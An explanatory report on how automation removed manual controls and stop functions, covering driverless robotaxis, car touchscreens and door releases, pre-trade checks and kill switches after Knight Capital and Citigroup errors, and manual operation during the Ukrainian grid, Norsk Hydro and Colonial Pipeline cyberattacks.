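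Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October and marked its whole response confidential, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026), so outsiders cannot examine its reasoning. NHTSA had announced no ruling by 3 December, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). Morrison had told a recent workshop that the final rules would come soon. Tesla had by then extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December. The new rules would set requirements for future cars, but would not settle whether the cars already carrying passengers complied when Tesla certified them.

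### Is a pedal any use without a driver?

Morrison told CNBC that if nobody will ever drive a vehicle, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". A control that no occupant is meant to use costs money. It may also cause harm, because a passenger who accidentally steps on a brake pedal would override the software in moving traffic. If 5,000 robotaxis each carried 20 parties a day, and one party in 100,000 pressed the pedal by mistake, the fleet would make one unnecessary stop a day on average. The pedal would have to prevent a good deal of damage to justify those stops.

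The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members license drivers and enforce vehicle safety rules, opposes the change. In comments to NHTSA, AAMVA (2026) argued that police and firefighters have always relied on manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies, and need them most when a vehicle stops working. It asked the agency to keep manual brakes and to settle how passengers will stop these cars before it removes anything. NHTSA has so far said it "is taking no position at this time" on that question. It intends to treat bad designs as safety defects and may write a standard later.

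AAMVA's argument is stronger for stopping a car than for moving one. Firefighters pushing a dead taxi out of an intersection need to release the parking brake and turn the wheels, which a brake pedal would not help them do. The proposed standard would require a parking brake that stays on mechanically when the power fails. That is right for a car parked on a hill but may be the opposite of what a fire crew wants. The regulator makes a convincing argument about passengers who face backwards and may not know how to drive. But anyone can press a stop control, so Morrison's argument about driving is no reason to leave the design of that control to each manufacturer.

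NHTSA's limited powers make this gap more serious. In the Zoox decision, the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for the software that replaces the driver, and that it cannot demand better driving as a condition of an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of stopping distance, which the agency can compare with that of a car with a brake pedal. The agency can establish that the brakes work when the software applies them, but not that the software will apply them when it should. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to prove equivalent safety before they remove a pilot from the cockpit, while NHTSA is letting carmakers remove the driver's controls before anyone has written a test for the software.

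NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop such tests, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Until the tests are ready, it depends on investigations and recalls, which can work quickly. After Morrison warned developers in July about driverless cars obstructing emergency services, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to correct software that might not detect heavy smoke. But a recall comes after someone has found the fault, and a software update cannot add a control that a car was built without.

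### What replaces the wheel

A passenger can usually ask a driverless car to stop. The Cybercab's Stop button sends the request to the driving software, so it is useful if the passenger feels ill or sees a danger the car has missed, but much less useful if the software has failed. A stop control that applied the brakes through a separate circuit would protect against that failure too, but it could leave the car stopped in a lane of moving traffic.

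Remote assistance replaces some of the judgement of a missing driver. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras and answers a query from its software or suggests a path around an obstacle, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. Zoox calls these workers "TeleGuidance tacticians", and they monitored its demonstration rides, according to NHTSA. One person can look after many cars because most of them need no help at any given moment. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 such workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This is far cheaper than a driver in each car, provided that the cars do not all need help at once. But a remote worker cannot help with a hazard that develops in a second or two.

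The arrangement also depends on a data connection. On the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars in San Francisco belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes, according to internal messages that *Wired* published. As many as 20 of them blocked streets near the centre, some of them in crosswalks. Remote staff needed the same connection to move the cars, so Cruise sent employees who got in and drove cars away.

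They could do so because the cars were adapted Chevrolet Bolts with steering wheels. The Origin, which Cruise meant to use next, had none. A fleet of Origins in the same position would have needed tow trucks, or some other way for people on the street to move them. A remote fallback can therefore fail together with the automation it supports, just as spare channels in an aircraft can fail together when they share a fault, though one such night does not show that every robotaxi needs a wheel.

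Emergency crews are the last resort. Zoox gave NHTSA a response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for these crews, and the agency is drafting new guidance on how driverless cars should behave around emergency workers. A crew can learn from instructions how to cut the power or reach a passenger, but it still has no more time to do so, and each new design adds another procedure to learn.

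### From buttons to screens

Cars that people still drive have been losing physical controls too. Carmakers have moved the switches for heating, lights and sometimes wipers to a touchscreen, including those that override automatic settings. If automatic wipers run at the wrong speed for the rain, the driver may have to find a menu to correct them.

Carmakers are replacing buttons with touchscreens mostly to cut costs. Since 2018, US rules have required new cars to have a rear-view camera display, so nearly every new car already has a screen. Adding a function to that screen takes only software, while a button needs a switch, wiring, a mould and a durability test, and sometimes a different version for each trim level. Carmakers can also redesign a screen menu late in development, or after selling the car.

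Touchscreens take more of a driver's attention than buttons do, because drivers can find a familiar knob by touch, which is difficult on flat glass. In 2022, the Swedish magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed how long drivers took to complete four simple tasks, such as changing the radio station and adjusting the heating, at 110 kilometres an hour. In a 2005 Volvo with buttons, they needed 10 seconds, during which the car covered about 300 metres. In the slowest modern car, an MG, they needed almost 45 seconds and nearly 1.4 kilometres. The test measured time rather than crashes. Layout also matters a lot, since drivers needed less than 14 seconds in two modern cars with touchscreens.

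In January 2026, Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for European buyers, began rewarding separate physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call. It had announced the change two years earlier. A manufacturer that puts these functions on a screen loses points but can still sell the car. The list does not include heating or radio volume, which drivers adjust far more often than they use the emergency call.

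### Doors that need electricity

In many electric cars, the passenger presses a switch and a motor releases the door latch. The outside handle lies flush with the bodywork, which looks neat and slightly reduces drag. If a crash cuts the power, people inside need a mechanical release, which may be under a trim panel or in a door pocket, and rescuers outside may have nothing to pull.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that at least 15 people had died over about ten years in a dozen crashes in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a burning Tesla. Some might have died anyway, since a crash can jam an ordinary door. The handles have also failed without a crash. In September 2025, NHTSA began investigating the Tesla Model Y after parents reported that the outside handles stopped working when they had put a child in the car or were about to take one out. Some parents broke a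 window to get in.

In October 2025, bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a burning Xiaomi SU7. Early in 2026, China's industry ministry issued a standard that requires a mechanical backup release on the inside and outside of every car door except the tailgate. The outside handle must leave room for a hand, and the inside one must be clearly marked. The rule applies to newly approved models from 1 January 2027, and manufacturers have until 2029 to change models already approved. Euro NCAP now also checks that powered handles still work after a crash test, but the result only counts towards a car's score.

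### Can a rating do the work of a law?

A rating gives a manufacturer a reason to keep a control if losing the points would cost more than the control does. Suppose physical buttons add €50 to the cost of each car, and the manufacturer makes 100,000 cars a year. The buttons then cost €5 million a year. If losing a star would reduce sales by 2 percent and the manufacturer earns €3,000 on each car, it would lose €6 million, so it keeps the buttons. But if better crash protection would earn the same number of stars without the buttons, the manufacturer can remove them and save the €5 million. The rating therefore has its full effect only on cars near the threshold between one star level and the next.

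Ratings have hurt sales before. The Rover 100 received one star from Euro NCAP in 1997, and its maker soon withdrew it. The evidence that ratings are bringing buttons back is more ambiguous. Volkswagen's design chief, Andreas Mindt, told *Autocar* in 2025 that all its new models would have physical controls for the volume, the heating on each side, the fan and the hazard lights, and called their removal a mistake. Of these, only the hazard lights are on Euro NCAP's list, so customer complaints probably mattered more than rating points. Hyundai's designers said that focus group participants became annoyed when they could not find a control in a hurry. Tesla replaced the Model 3's indicator stalk with buttons on the steering wheel, then brought the stalk back in 2025 in China, which is outside Euro NCAP's market. The US Navy, whose ships do not receive such ratings, has also gone back to physical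 throttles.

Carmakers have therefore changed their designs without a legal ban. The new criteria may have strengthened the case for doing so, but nobody has separated their effect from that of driver irritation. Market pressure of any kind is also likely to work better for buttons than for door releases, because drivers soon notice a bad screen but may own a car for ten years without needing the mechanical door release. Tesla's design chief said in September 2025 that the company was working on a handle that combined the electric and manual releases. By then, regulators in both China and the United States were looking at the problem. China's rule will apply to every carmaker competing in that market, regardless of buyers' preferences.

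A star rating would do even less to keep the steering wheel in a robotaxi, because the operator chooses the car and the passenger takes whichever one arrives. The people stuck behind it when it stops haven't bought the car or the ride.

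## How did the race for speed remove checks from trading, and what brought them back?

Only members of a stock exchange can send orders to it, so a hedge fund has to trade there through a broker that is a member. The fund's order normally passes through the broker's computers, which can check that the fund has enough credit and that the price makes sense. In the 2000s, some trading firms were racing to reach the exchange a few millionths of a second before their rivals, and every check slowed them down. Some brokers therefore gave clients what traders called naked access, which let them send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, with no check on the way.

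### Orders that nobody checked

Besides speed, naked access offered clients lower fees. Exchanges charge less to members that trade a lot, so a broker could reduce fees for many clients by pooling their orders under its code. Clients could also keep their strategies confidential. But the broker was still legally responsible for everything traded under its code, and it might not find out what a client had done until afterwards. Some brokers relied on the client's assurance that it had its own checks.

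The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2009 that naked access, which let orders reach the market unchecked, accounted for an estimated 38 percent of trading volume in US shares. The estimate, from the consultancy Aite Group, is uncertain. Lime Brokerage, a broker that wanted regulation, cited a range of 10 to 38 percent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, worried about how many orders a faulty program could place before anybody noticed. Fast programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC (2010) calculated that a program malfunctioning for two minutes would place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million if each was for 300 shares at $20. Even if someone stopped it after ten seconds, it would already have placed $60 million in orders.

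Smaller errors were already happening, though not all of them involved naked access. In September 2008, a large number of mistaken orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit.

Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC expected that competition could force them to offer it anyway.

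### A check before every order

The SEC ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010. Since July 2011, a broker's computers have had to check every order before it reaches the exchange. They must reject an order if it would take the client over a preset credit limit, looks like an accidental repeat, or has an implausible price or size, such as when someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 types 2 shares at $2,000. The broker must control the checks itself, with limited exceptions for clients that are also brokers. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

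Goldman Sachs suggested measuring a client's exposure by completed trades instead of orders. The SEC refused, because a fast program can run up an enormous exposure before the trades are counted, but it allowed brokers to discount orders that were unlikely to lead to a trade. A broker could also split a client's limit between exchanges. A $1 million limit split equally between five exchanges would give each $200,000, and each check could run without waiting for data from the other four. However, the client could not move an unused allowance from one exchange to another.

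The SEC expected the rule to cost the industry $114.4 million at first and $112.9 million a year after that. Across 1,375 brokers, each figure averages a little over $80,000 per firm. Several firms gave much higher estimates. One put the technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and the broker Wedbush said more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figures were averages, that most brokers already had most of the controls, and that it had assumed only one in twenty would need to build a system from scratch. Both sides could be right, because the firms with the most to build also had the most reason to complain. But if every broker had to pay $1 million a year, the total would be nearly $1.4 billion a year, and the case for the rule would be much weaker.

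### A delay that everyone shares

One commenter also said that some small trading firms would not survive the added latency because their programs would no longer be fast enough to make a profit. Others predicted that small firms would leave the market and that investors would have fewer people to trade with. The SEC accepted that this might happen but still judged the rule worthwhile.

The objection is incomplete because a rule for everyone prevents any broker from gaining a speed advantage by skipping checks. Suppose two brokers each earn $10 million a year from fast traders. Checking orders costs a broker $100,000 a year, while skipping the checks costs it an average of $2 million a year in losses from errors. If only one broker skips them, its faster service draws $4 million of business from the other. The broker that skips the checks then makes $12 million, and the other makes $5.9 million.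 If both skip them, neither is faster, and each makes $8 million. Each broker is better off skipping the checks whatever the other does, yet each would make $9.9 million if both checked. A rule requiring both to check would therefore leave each $1.9 million a year better off than if both skipped, even before counting the harm that errors do to others.

This works because a trading firm's speed matters mostly in comparison with its competitors' speed. When two firms want the same shares at the same price, the exchange usually fills the order that arrived first. If a check delays both orders by five microseconds, the same firm still wins. A similar rule would be more disruptive in a warehouse, where waiting for a person's approval reduces the amount of work done even if every competitor has to wait too.

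The SEC also applied the rule to brokers' own orders, as well as their clients'. Some commenters had wanted it to exempt kinds of trading they considered less risky than naked access. But brokers who could skip the checks on their own trades would have been faster than their clients. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, warned against giving brokers' own business an advantage, and Wedbush argued that filtering all orders would eliminate the "speed differential" and so encourage firms to use the controls.

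Firms could still compete over who checked fastest, and this competition reduced the time that checks took. Markets Media's *Why the SEC's Market Access Rule is the Critical Test for Compliance* (2012) described specialised chips that carried out the required checks in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), with almost no effect on latency. The article relied partly on people who sold trading technology, so it may have been optimistic. Even so, the fastest option before the rule was to have no check, and the rule had given vendors 1,375 potential customers for a fast one.

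Theo Hildyard, a manager at one of the vendors, Progress Software, asked whether the checks could ever be truly effective if firms kept making them as quick, "and therefore simple", as possible. A chip can easily compare an order's size with a limit, but it may take longer to work out whether a thousand reasonable-looking orders make sense together.

The rule did end naked access. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, writes in *Market Access* that the practice has "effectively been prohibited". Small firms may have paid more than their share, since the SEC conceded that some small brokers might have to merge.

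### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital was still able to send millions of unchecked orders. The New Jersey firm, which accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million that day because of a piece of software it had stopped using nine years earlier.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

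In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started the old function without its counter. It kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

The fault was set off by 212 small customer orders. While trying to fill them, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, according to the SEC (2013) settlement announcement. It traded 397 million shares and was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight was doing more than half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices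 and others got better ones.

Knight could have caught the error before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff saw something wrong when trading began. A screen that tracked the firm's positions showed shares piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it stopped nothing. The screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost at once.

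Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff may have hesitated because disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' trading. But the error cost an average of $10 million a minute, while Knight's 2011 revenue was about $1.4 billion, or less than $6 million per trading day. Closing the entire firm for a day would have cost less in revenue than one more minute of the error, although some customers might have left for good.

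### What the rule left to the firm

Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and lets each broker decide what that means. This flexibility makes sense for an industry that includes both small brokers and very fast traders, but each broker has to notice which controls are missing. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had several checks on orders going into the router but too few on the orders coming out. A simple comparison of the two would have shown that 212 orders had become millions.

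Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

The chief executive's certificate, which was meant to make a senior person responsible, did not help either. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. According to the SEC, this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that the firm complied. The chief executive would probably have signed a correctly worded certificate just as readily.

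Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the error had cost it. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, although exchanges had brought earlier ones, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. A larger fine might not have changed much, because Knight, like Boeing with the 737 MAX, bore a large part of the loss itself and still misjudged the risk.

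The SEC's findings do not suggest that Knight left out the check to save time. Competition explains naked access well, but Knight's omission looks more like ordinary neglect, which an industry-wide rule does less to fix. The case also can't show how well the rule works in general, and nobody publishes a count of the faulty orders that brokers' checks have blocked. Knight lost about as much as the SEC estimated the rule would cost the whole industry in four years, so the checks would not have to prevent many such errors to be worth the cost.

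### The kill function

The European Union specified in more detail than the SEC how a person should be able to stop a trading program. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions in their account were coming from.

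Firms asked whether this meant building a single button for all their systems. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it did not. A firm may combine switches and procedures, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders. Software companies now sell the function ready-made. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page, created because of the EU rule, where a user can cancel orders by trader, account or algorithm and must then confirm the choice.

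The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, or when the exchange finds orders duplicated by mistake. The exchange's switch is valuable because a fault that disables a firm's trading system may also disable the firm's own switch.

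Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If someone at Knight had pressed a cancel button, the firm would still have owned everything it had already bought, and the router would have kept sending new orders until somebody shut it down. RTS 6 therefore separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. A firm that stops trading abruptly may also be left with positions it was about to balance.

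Most of the safeguards in RTS 6 are automatic. Software blocks orders with an unusual price, value or size. Another control disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times. Alerts must appear within five seconds. Firms must also test their controls each year at twice the peak traffic of the previous six months, which might have exposed the lag in a screen like Knight's.

People set the limits and decide what happens after a control has acted. When the counter disables a system, the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a trader wants to send an order that the checks have blocked, the risk department must verify it and a designated person must approve it. This approval prompt applies only to the few orders that the software has stopped, and some developers of AI agents use the same arrangement. The arrangement follows Bainbridge's advice that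 a failure that develops in seconds needs an automatic response. An employee who takes five minutes to decide can't stop a program like Knight's in time, but can decide whether to restart one that has already stopped.

### Warnings a trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion.

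Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss all the warnings at once without reading them, and did. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Several share indices briefly fell sharply, and Citigroup lost about $48 million. Two British regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

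The trader's stop control worked partly because the algorithm sold slowly. If it had sent the whole order at once, the trader might have cancelled too late. The approval prompt failed because a person could get past it without learning anything. RTS 6, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU, required a second person to approve the release of a blocked order. But this part of the order had triggered only warnings, so the trader could proceed alone.

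Regulators criticised Citigroup for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Firms dislike hard blocks because they also stop genuine large orders, and a client may lose money while waiting for an exception. But a limit can be set well above normal orders and still catch an error of this size. If the largest genuine basket a desk had ever sold was worth $2 billion, a $10 billion block would almost never delay a real order, and it would have stopped Citigroup's basket without anyone having to read a warning.

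After the error, ESMA questioned a sample of firms about their checks, and in January 2024 it began a joint exercise with national regulators to examine how firms applied them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carried out a similar review of firms that trade their own money, many of which depend on speed, and published the results in *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The ten firms' compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses including incomplete documents, inconsistent testing records, and uncertainty about who was responsible for the trading controls.

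The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two of the ten firms for formal attestations that they were making progress. The findings are somewhat reassuring, because the firms had controls to review. But more than seven years after the rules took effect, some firms still could not say clearly who was looking after those controls. Knight also had an incomplete description of its controls before its accident, and its staff spent much of their review time correcting that description.

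### Halting the market

US exchanges also have a control that stops trading for everyone at once, which they introduced after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next morning. Competition can't easily remove this kind of control, because no trader can gain by opting out.

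A halt helps only if its threshold suits the failure. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered, in what became known as the flash crash. The market-wide halt did not operate because it then required a 10 percent fall, and the market fell by slightly less. An automatic control on the Chicago futures exchange did operate, pausing trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover afterwards. The pause apparently gave buyers' programs time to return, though it was hardly long enough for a person to understand the crash.

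Within weeks, exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares. On 16 June, one of these pauses stopped trading in the Washington Post Company after someone entered an order incorrectly. Regulators later lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall, which set off four halts in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, but nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

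A stop control can make a panic worse, as happened in China in January 2016. Its exchanges had just begun halting trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and for the rest of the day after 7 percent. The thresholds were so close together that traders who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system after four days.

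### Regulation AT

Rule 15c3-5 does not cover US futures trading, which has a different regulator from share trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required trading firms, their clearing brokers and the exchanges each to check automated orders before they were executed, and to be able to cancel them in an emergency. Many trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

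The provision that drew the most attention would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading programs available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice without the usual subpoena. This code may be a trading firm's most valuable secret, and firms feared that the government could not protect it from hackers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a member of the commission, strongly opposed the provision. In 2016, the CFTC offered a narrower version with fewer layers of checks and more protection for the code, but it did not win enough support. Giancarlo became chairman the following year, and the commission formally withdrew the proposal, known as Regulation AT, in June 2020.

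In December 2020, the CFTC adopted three short principles in its place. They require exchanges to have rules that prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, to check all electronic orders before executing them, and to report serious disruptions to the CFTC. They place no such duties directly on trading firms.

The CFTC might have succeeded if it had separated the checks from the demand for source code. Many firms already used such checks, and a uniform duty, like Rule 15c3-5, would have hurt them little because their rivals would have faced the same delay. That reasoning did not apply to handing over trade secrets. Even after the proposal failed, futures markets were less exposed than share markets had been in 2009. Since 2012, clearing brokers have had to screen automated orders against risk limits, and each exchange applies its own checks equally to every firm that trades there.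 Brokers and exchanges are less able to catch an unintended order that is within all the limits, because only the firm knows what it intended.

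## How did factories, pipelines and power grids lose the ability to run by hand?

An industrial plant runs on feedback loops. A sensor measures something, such as the level of liquid in a tank. Several times a second, a controller, usually a small computer near the equipment, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve. Operators in a control room follow hundreds of loops on screens, where they can change a target or set a valve themselves. Power grids and pipelines work the same way over longer distances, using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems to collect readings and send commands.

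Plants that could explode, burn or leak poison also have a safety shutdown system with its own sensors and controllers. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, this system closes valves or cuts the power, whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. An operator can usually also trigger it with a button. Most plants therefore still have a good way to shut down, but many can no longer keep making metal or moving fuel when the computers are down.

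### Manual mode moves into the computer

In the 1950s, each control loop had its own instrument on a panel, often beside the equipment, and many ran on compressed air. An operator who distrusted the controller could turn a knob that set the air pressure on the valve directly. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers replaced the panels with shared screens. The screens still offer a manual mode, but the operator's commands now travel through the same network and controller as the automatic commands, so a single fault can stop both.

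The remaining manual controls are out in the plant, either a handwheel on the valve or a bypass pipe with a valve that someone can turn by hand. A bypass needs about three extra valves for every automatic one, which adds cost and more places that can leak. Someone may also leave the bypass open, and then the controller no longer controls the flow. Leaving out the bypass therefore sometimes makes the plant safer.

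The larger saving is in wages. Suppose a pipeline has 40 pump stations. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes about five workers, so staffing them all takes about 200. At $100,000 each, they cost $20 million a year. If the company runs the stations from a control room with four desks, it needs 20 workers there and 30 travelling technicians to look after the equipment, which costs $5 million a year. But if the network fails, the 30 technicians, working 12-hour shifts, can staff only 15 of the 40 stations at a time, even if they all know how to run a station by hand.

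Moving people away from the equipment can also save lives. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded in 1974, 18 of the 28 people who died were in the control room. Operators are safer at a distance on almost every day a plant runs, so it is hard to argue for keeping a crew beside the machinery in case the network fails.

### Ukraine: breakers that people could still close

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016), the intruders had stolen passwords and apparently spent more than six months inside the companies' networks. They took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out, and used the ordinary control screens to open circuit breakers at at least 27 substations.

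The attackers then made the damage hard to reverse. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers remotely even if they recovered their workstations. They also wiped computers. At one company, they had reprogrammed a backup power supply to cut out during the blackout. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's customer phone line.

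Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about three to six hours. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks with limited capabilities, according to an official US account. Without the manual fallback, some customers might have waited days or weeks for new equipment, although the companies would presumably have found another way to reconnect part of the network sooner.

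Closing a breaker by hand is one of the easier ways to take over from automation. The breaker stays closed afterward, and a crew can reconnect one substation without coordinating every step with the crew at the next. The Ukrainian companies also still had people who knew how to work the breakers manually. *Wired* reported in 2016 that many grid control systems in the United States had no manual backup, so the damage from an attack there might take longer to repair. SANS and E-ISAC considered the three Ukrainian companies attractive targets because they were so automated that a control room operator, or anyone who took over the operator's computer, could open breakers at many substations.

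Restoring power by hand can be dangerous after an attack. In December 2016, malware cut power to part of Kyiv, and engineers restored it by hand in a little over an hour. The security firm Dragos later found that the malware had also tried to disable relays that protect the equipment from excessive current. It concluded that the attackers probably wanted the engineers to damage the equipment by reconnecting the power without this protection. That part of the attack failed, but a crew that takes over by hand needs to know which automatic protections still work, as well as which switch to close.

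### Norsk Hydro: running on paper

On 19 March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro found that criminals had encrypted its computers and wanted a ransom. Meyer (2019) reported that day, in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*, that the company had switched to manual operations "as far as possible". Norsk Hydro did not pay the ransom, and its technicians rebuilt the encrypted machines from backups.

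The fallback worked much better in some parts of the company than in others. According to Hydro, the divisions that refine raw materials, smelt and roll aluminium, and generate electricity kept production close to normal using labour-intensive manual procedures. Manual operation was particularly valuable in the smelters, where a stop control is of little use. If a smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the molten metal can solidify in its cells, and restarting them may take months.

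The Extruded Solutions division, which presses aluminium into shapes that customers order, such as window frames and car parts, suffered most. Its workers could run some presses by hand, but they also needed to know which shape to make, in which alloy and for whom, and that information was on the encrypted computers. A week after the attack, most of the division was producing at 70 to 80 percent of normal, but the unit that makes building parts had almost stopped. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to some plants to help colleagues run the lines the old way.

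Hydro first estimated the attack's financial impact for 2019 at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner, and later put the total at around 800 million. That was roughly two days of sales, based on that year's revenue of about 150 billion kroner. A complete stop for a week would have put nearly 3 billion kroner of sales at risk, besides any damage to the smelters. The difference is only a rough guide to the value of manual work, because Hydro would have recovered some of those sales later and some plants would have kept running without it.

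Insurers paid Hydro 216 million kroner in 2019 and 496 million in 2020, according to BTW Media, which together covered 89 percent of its 800 million kroner loss. A company that expects such payments has less reason to spend money on a fallback, unless the insurer asks about manual operation before setting the premium.

Some factories cannot switch to paper when their computers fail. In September 2025, a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped its car production for about five weeks. A car plant receives thousands of different parts in a sequence that matches the cars on the line, which is very hard to organise without computers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion in total and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It expected the carmaker to bear somewhat more than half of that. Much of the rest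 fell on suppliers and dealers, who had no say in how well the plants could run without their computers.

### Colonial Pipeline: quick to stop, slow to run

Colonial Pipeline operates 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New Jersey and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On the morning of 7 May 2021, its staff found a ransom note on a computer. A control room supervisor ordered a shutdown, which began at 5:55 and ended by 6:10, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021).

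The stop control therefore worked almost perfectly. The supervisor could use it without waiting for an executive. A month later, investigators had found no sign that the intruders had got from the office computers to the ones that ran the pipeline. But nobody knew this on the day, and the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators at a hearing that even a 1 percent chance that the intruders had reached those computers justified stopping.

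Workers went out to read pressure gauges so that Colonial could keep the pipe full and restart it faster. They also operated small sections of the pipeline by hand, without the computers. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the company moved nearly a million barrels this way within days. Colonial normally carries about 100 million gallons, or 2.4 million barrels, a day, so this was about ten hours' worth of fuel during a shutdown of more than five days, or less than 8 percent of normal. It may still have mattered a good deal to places that were about to run out.

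In *Senate Hearing 117-429*, Senator Josh Hawley asked Blount whether the company could run the whole system by hand. Blount replied that the operations team had discussed it and judged that repairing the computers would be quicker. He said that many of the people who had once run the pipeline manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that the last of that generation had made the partial operation possible. If the attack had come ten years later, the company might not have been able to run even part of the pipeline by hand.

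A pipeline is harder to run by hand than a set of substations. The pumps along it have to work together, so a crew at one station needs to know what crews hundreds of miles away are doing. Closing a valve too fast sends a pressure wave back through the fuel at about a kilometre a second, which can burst the pipe. Restoring the computers first may well have been right given the staff Colonial had.

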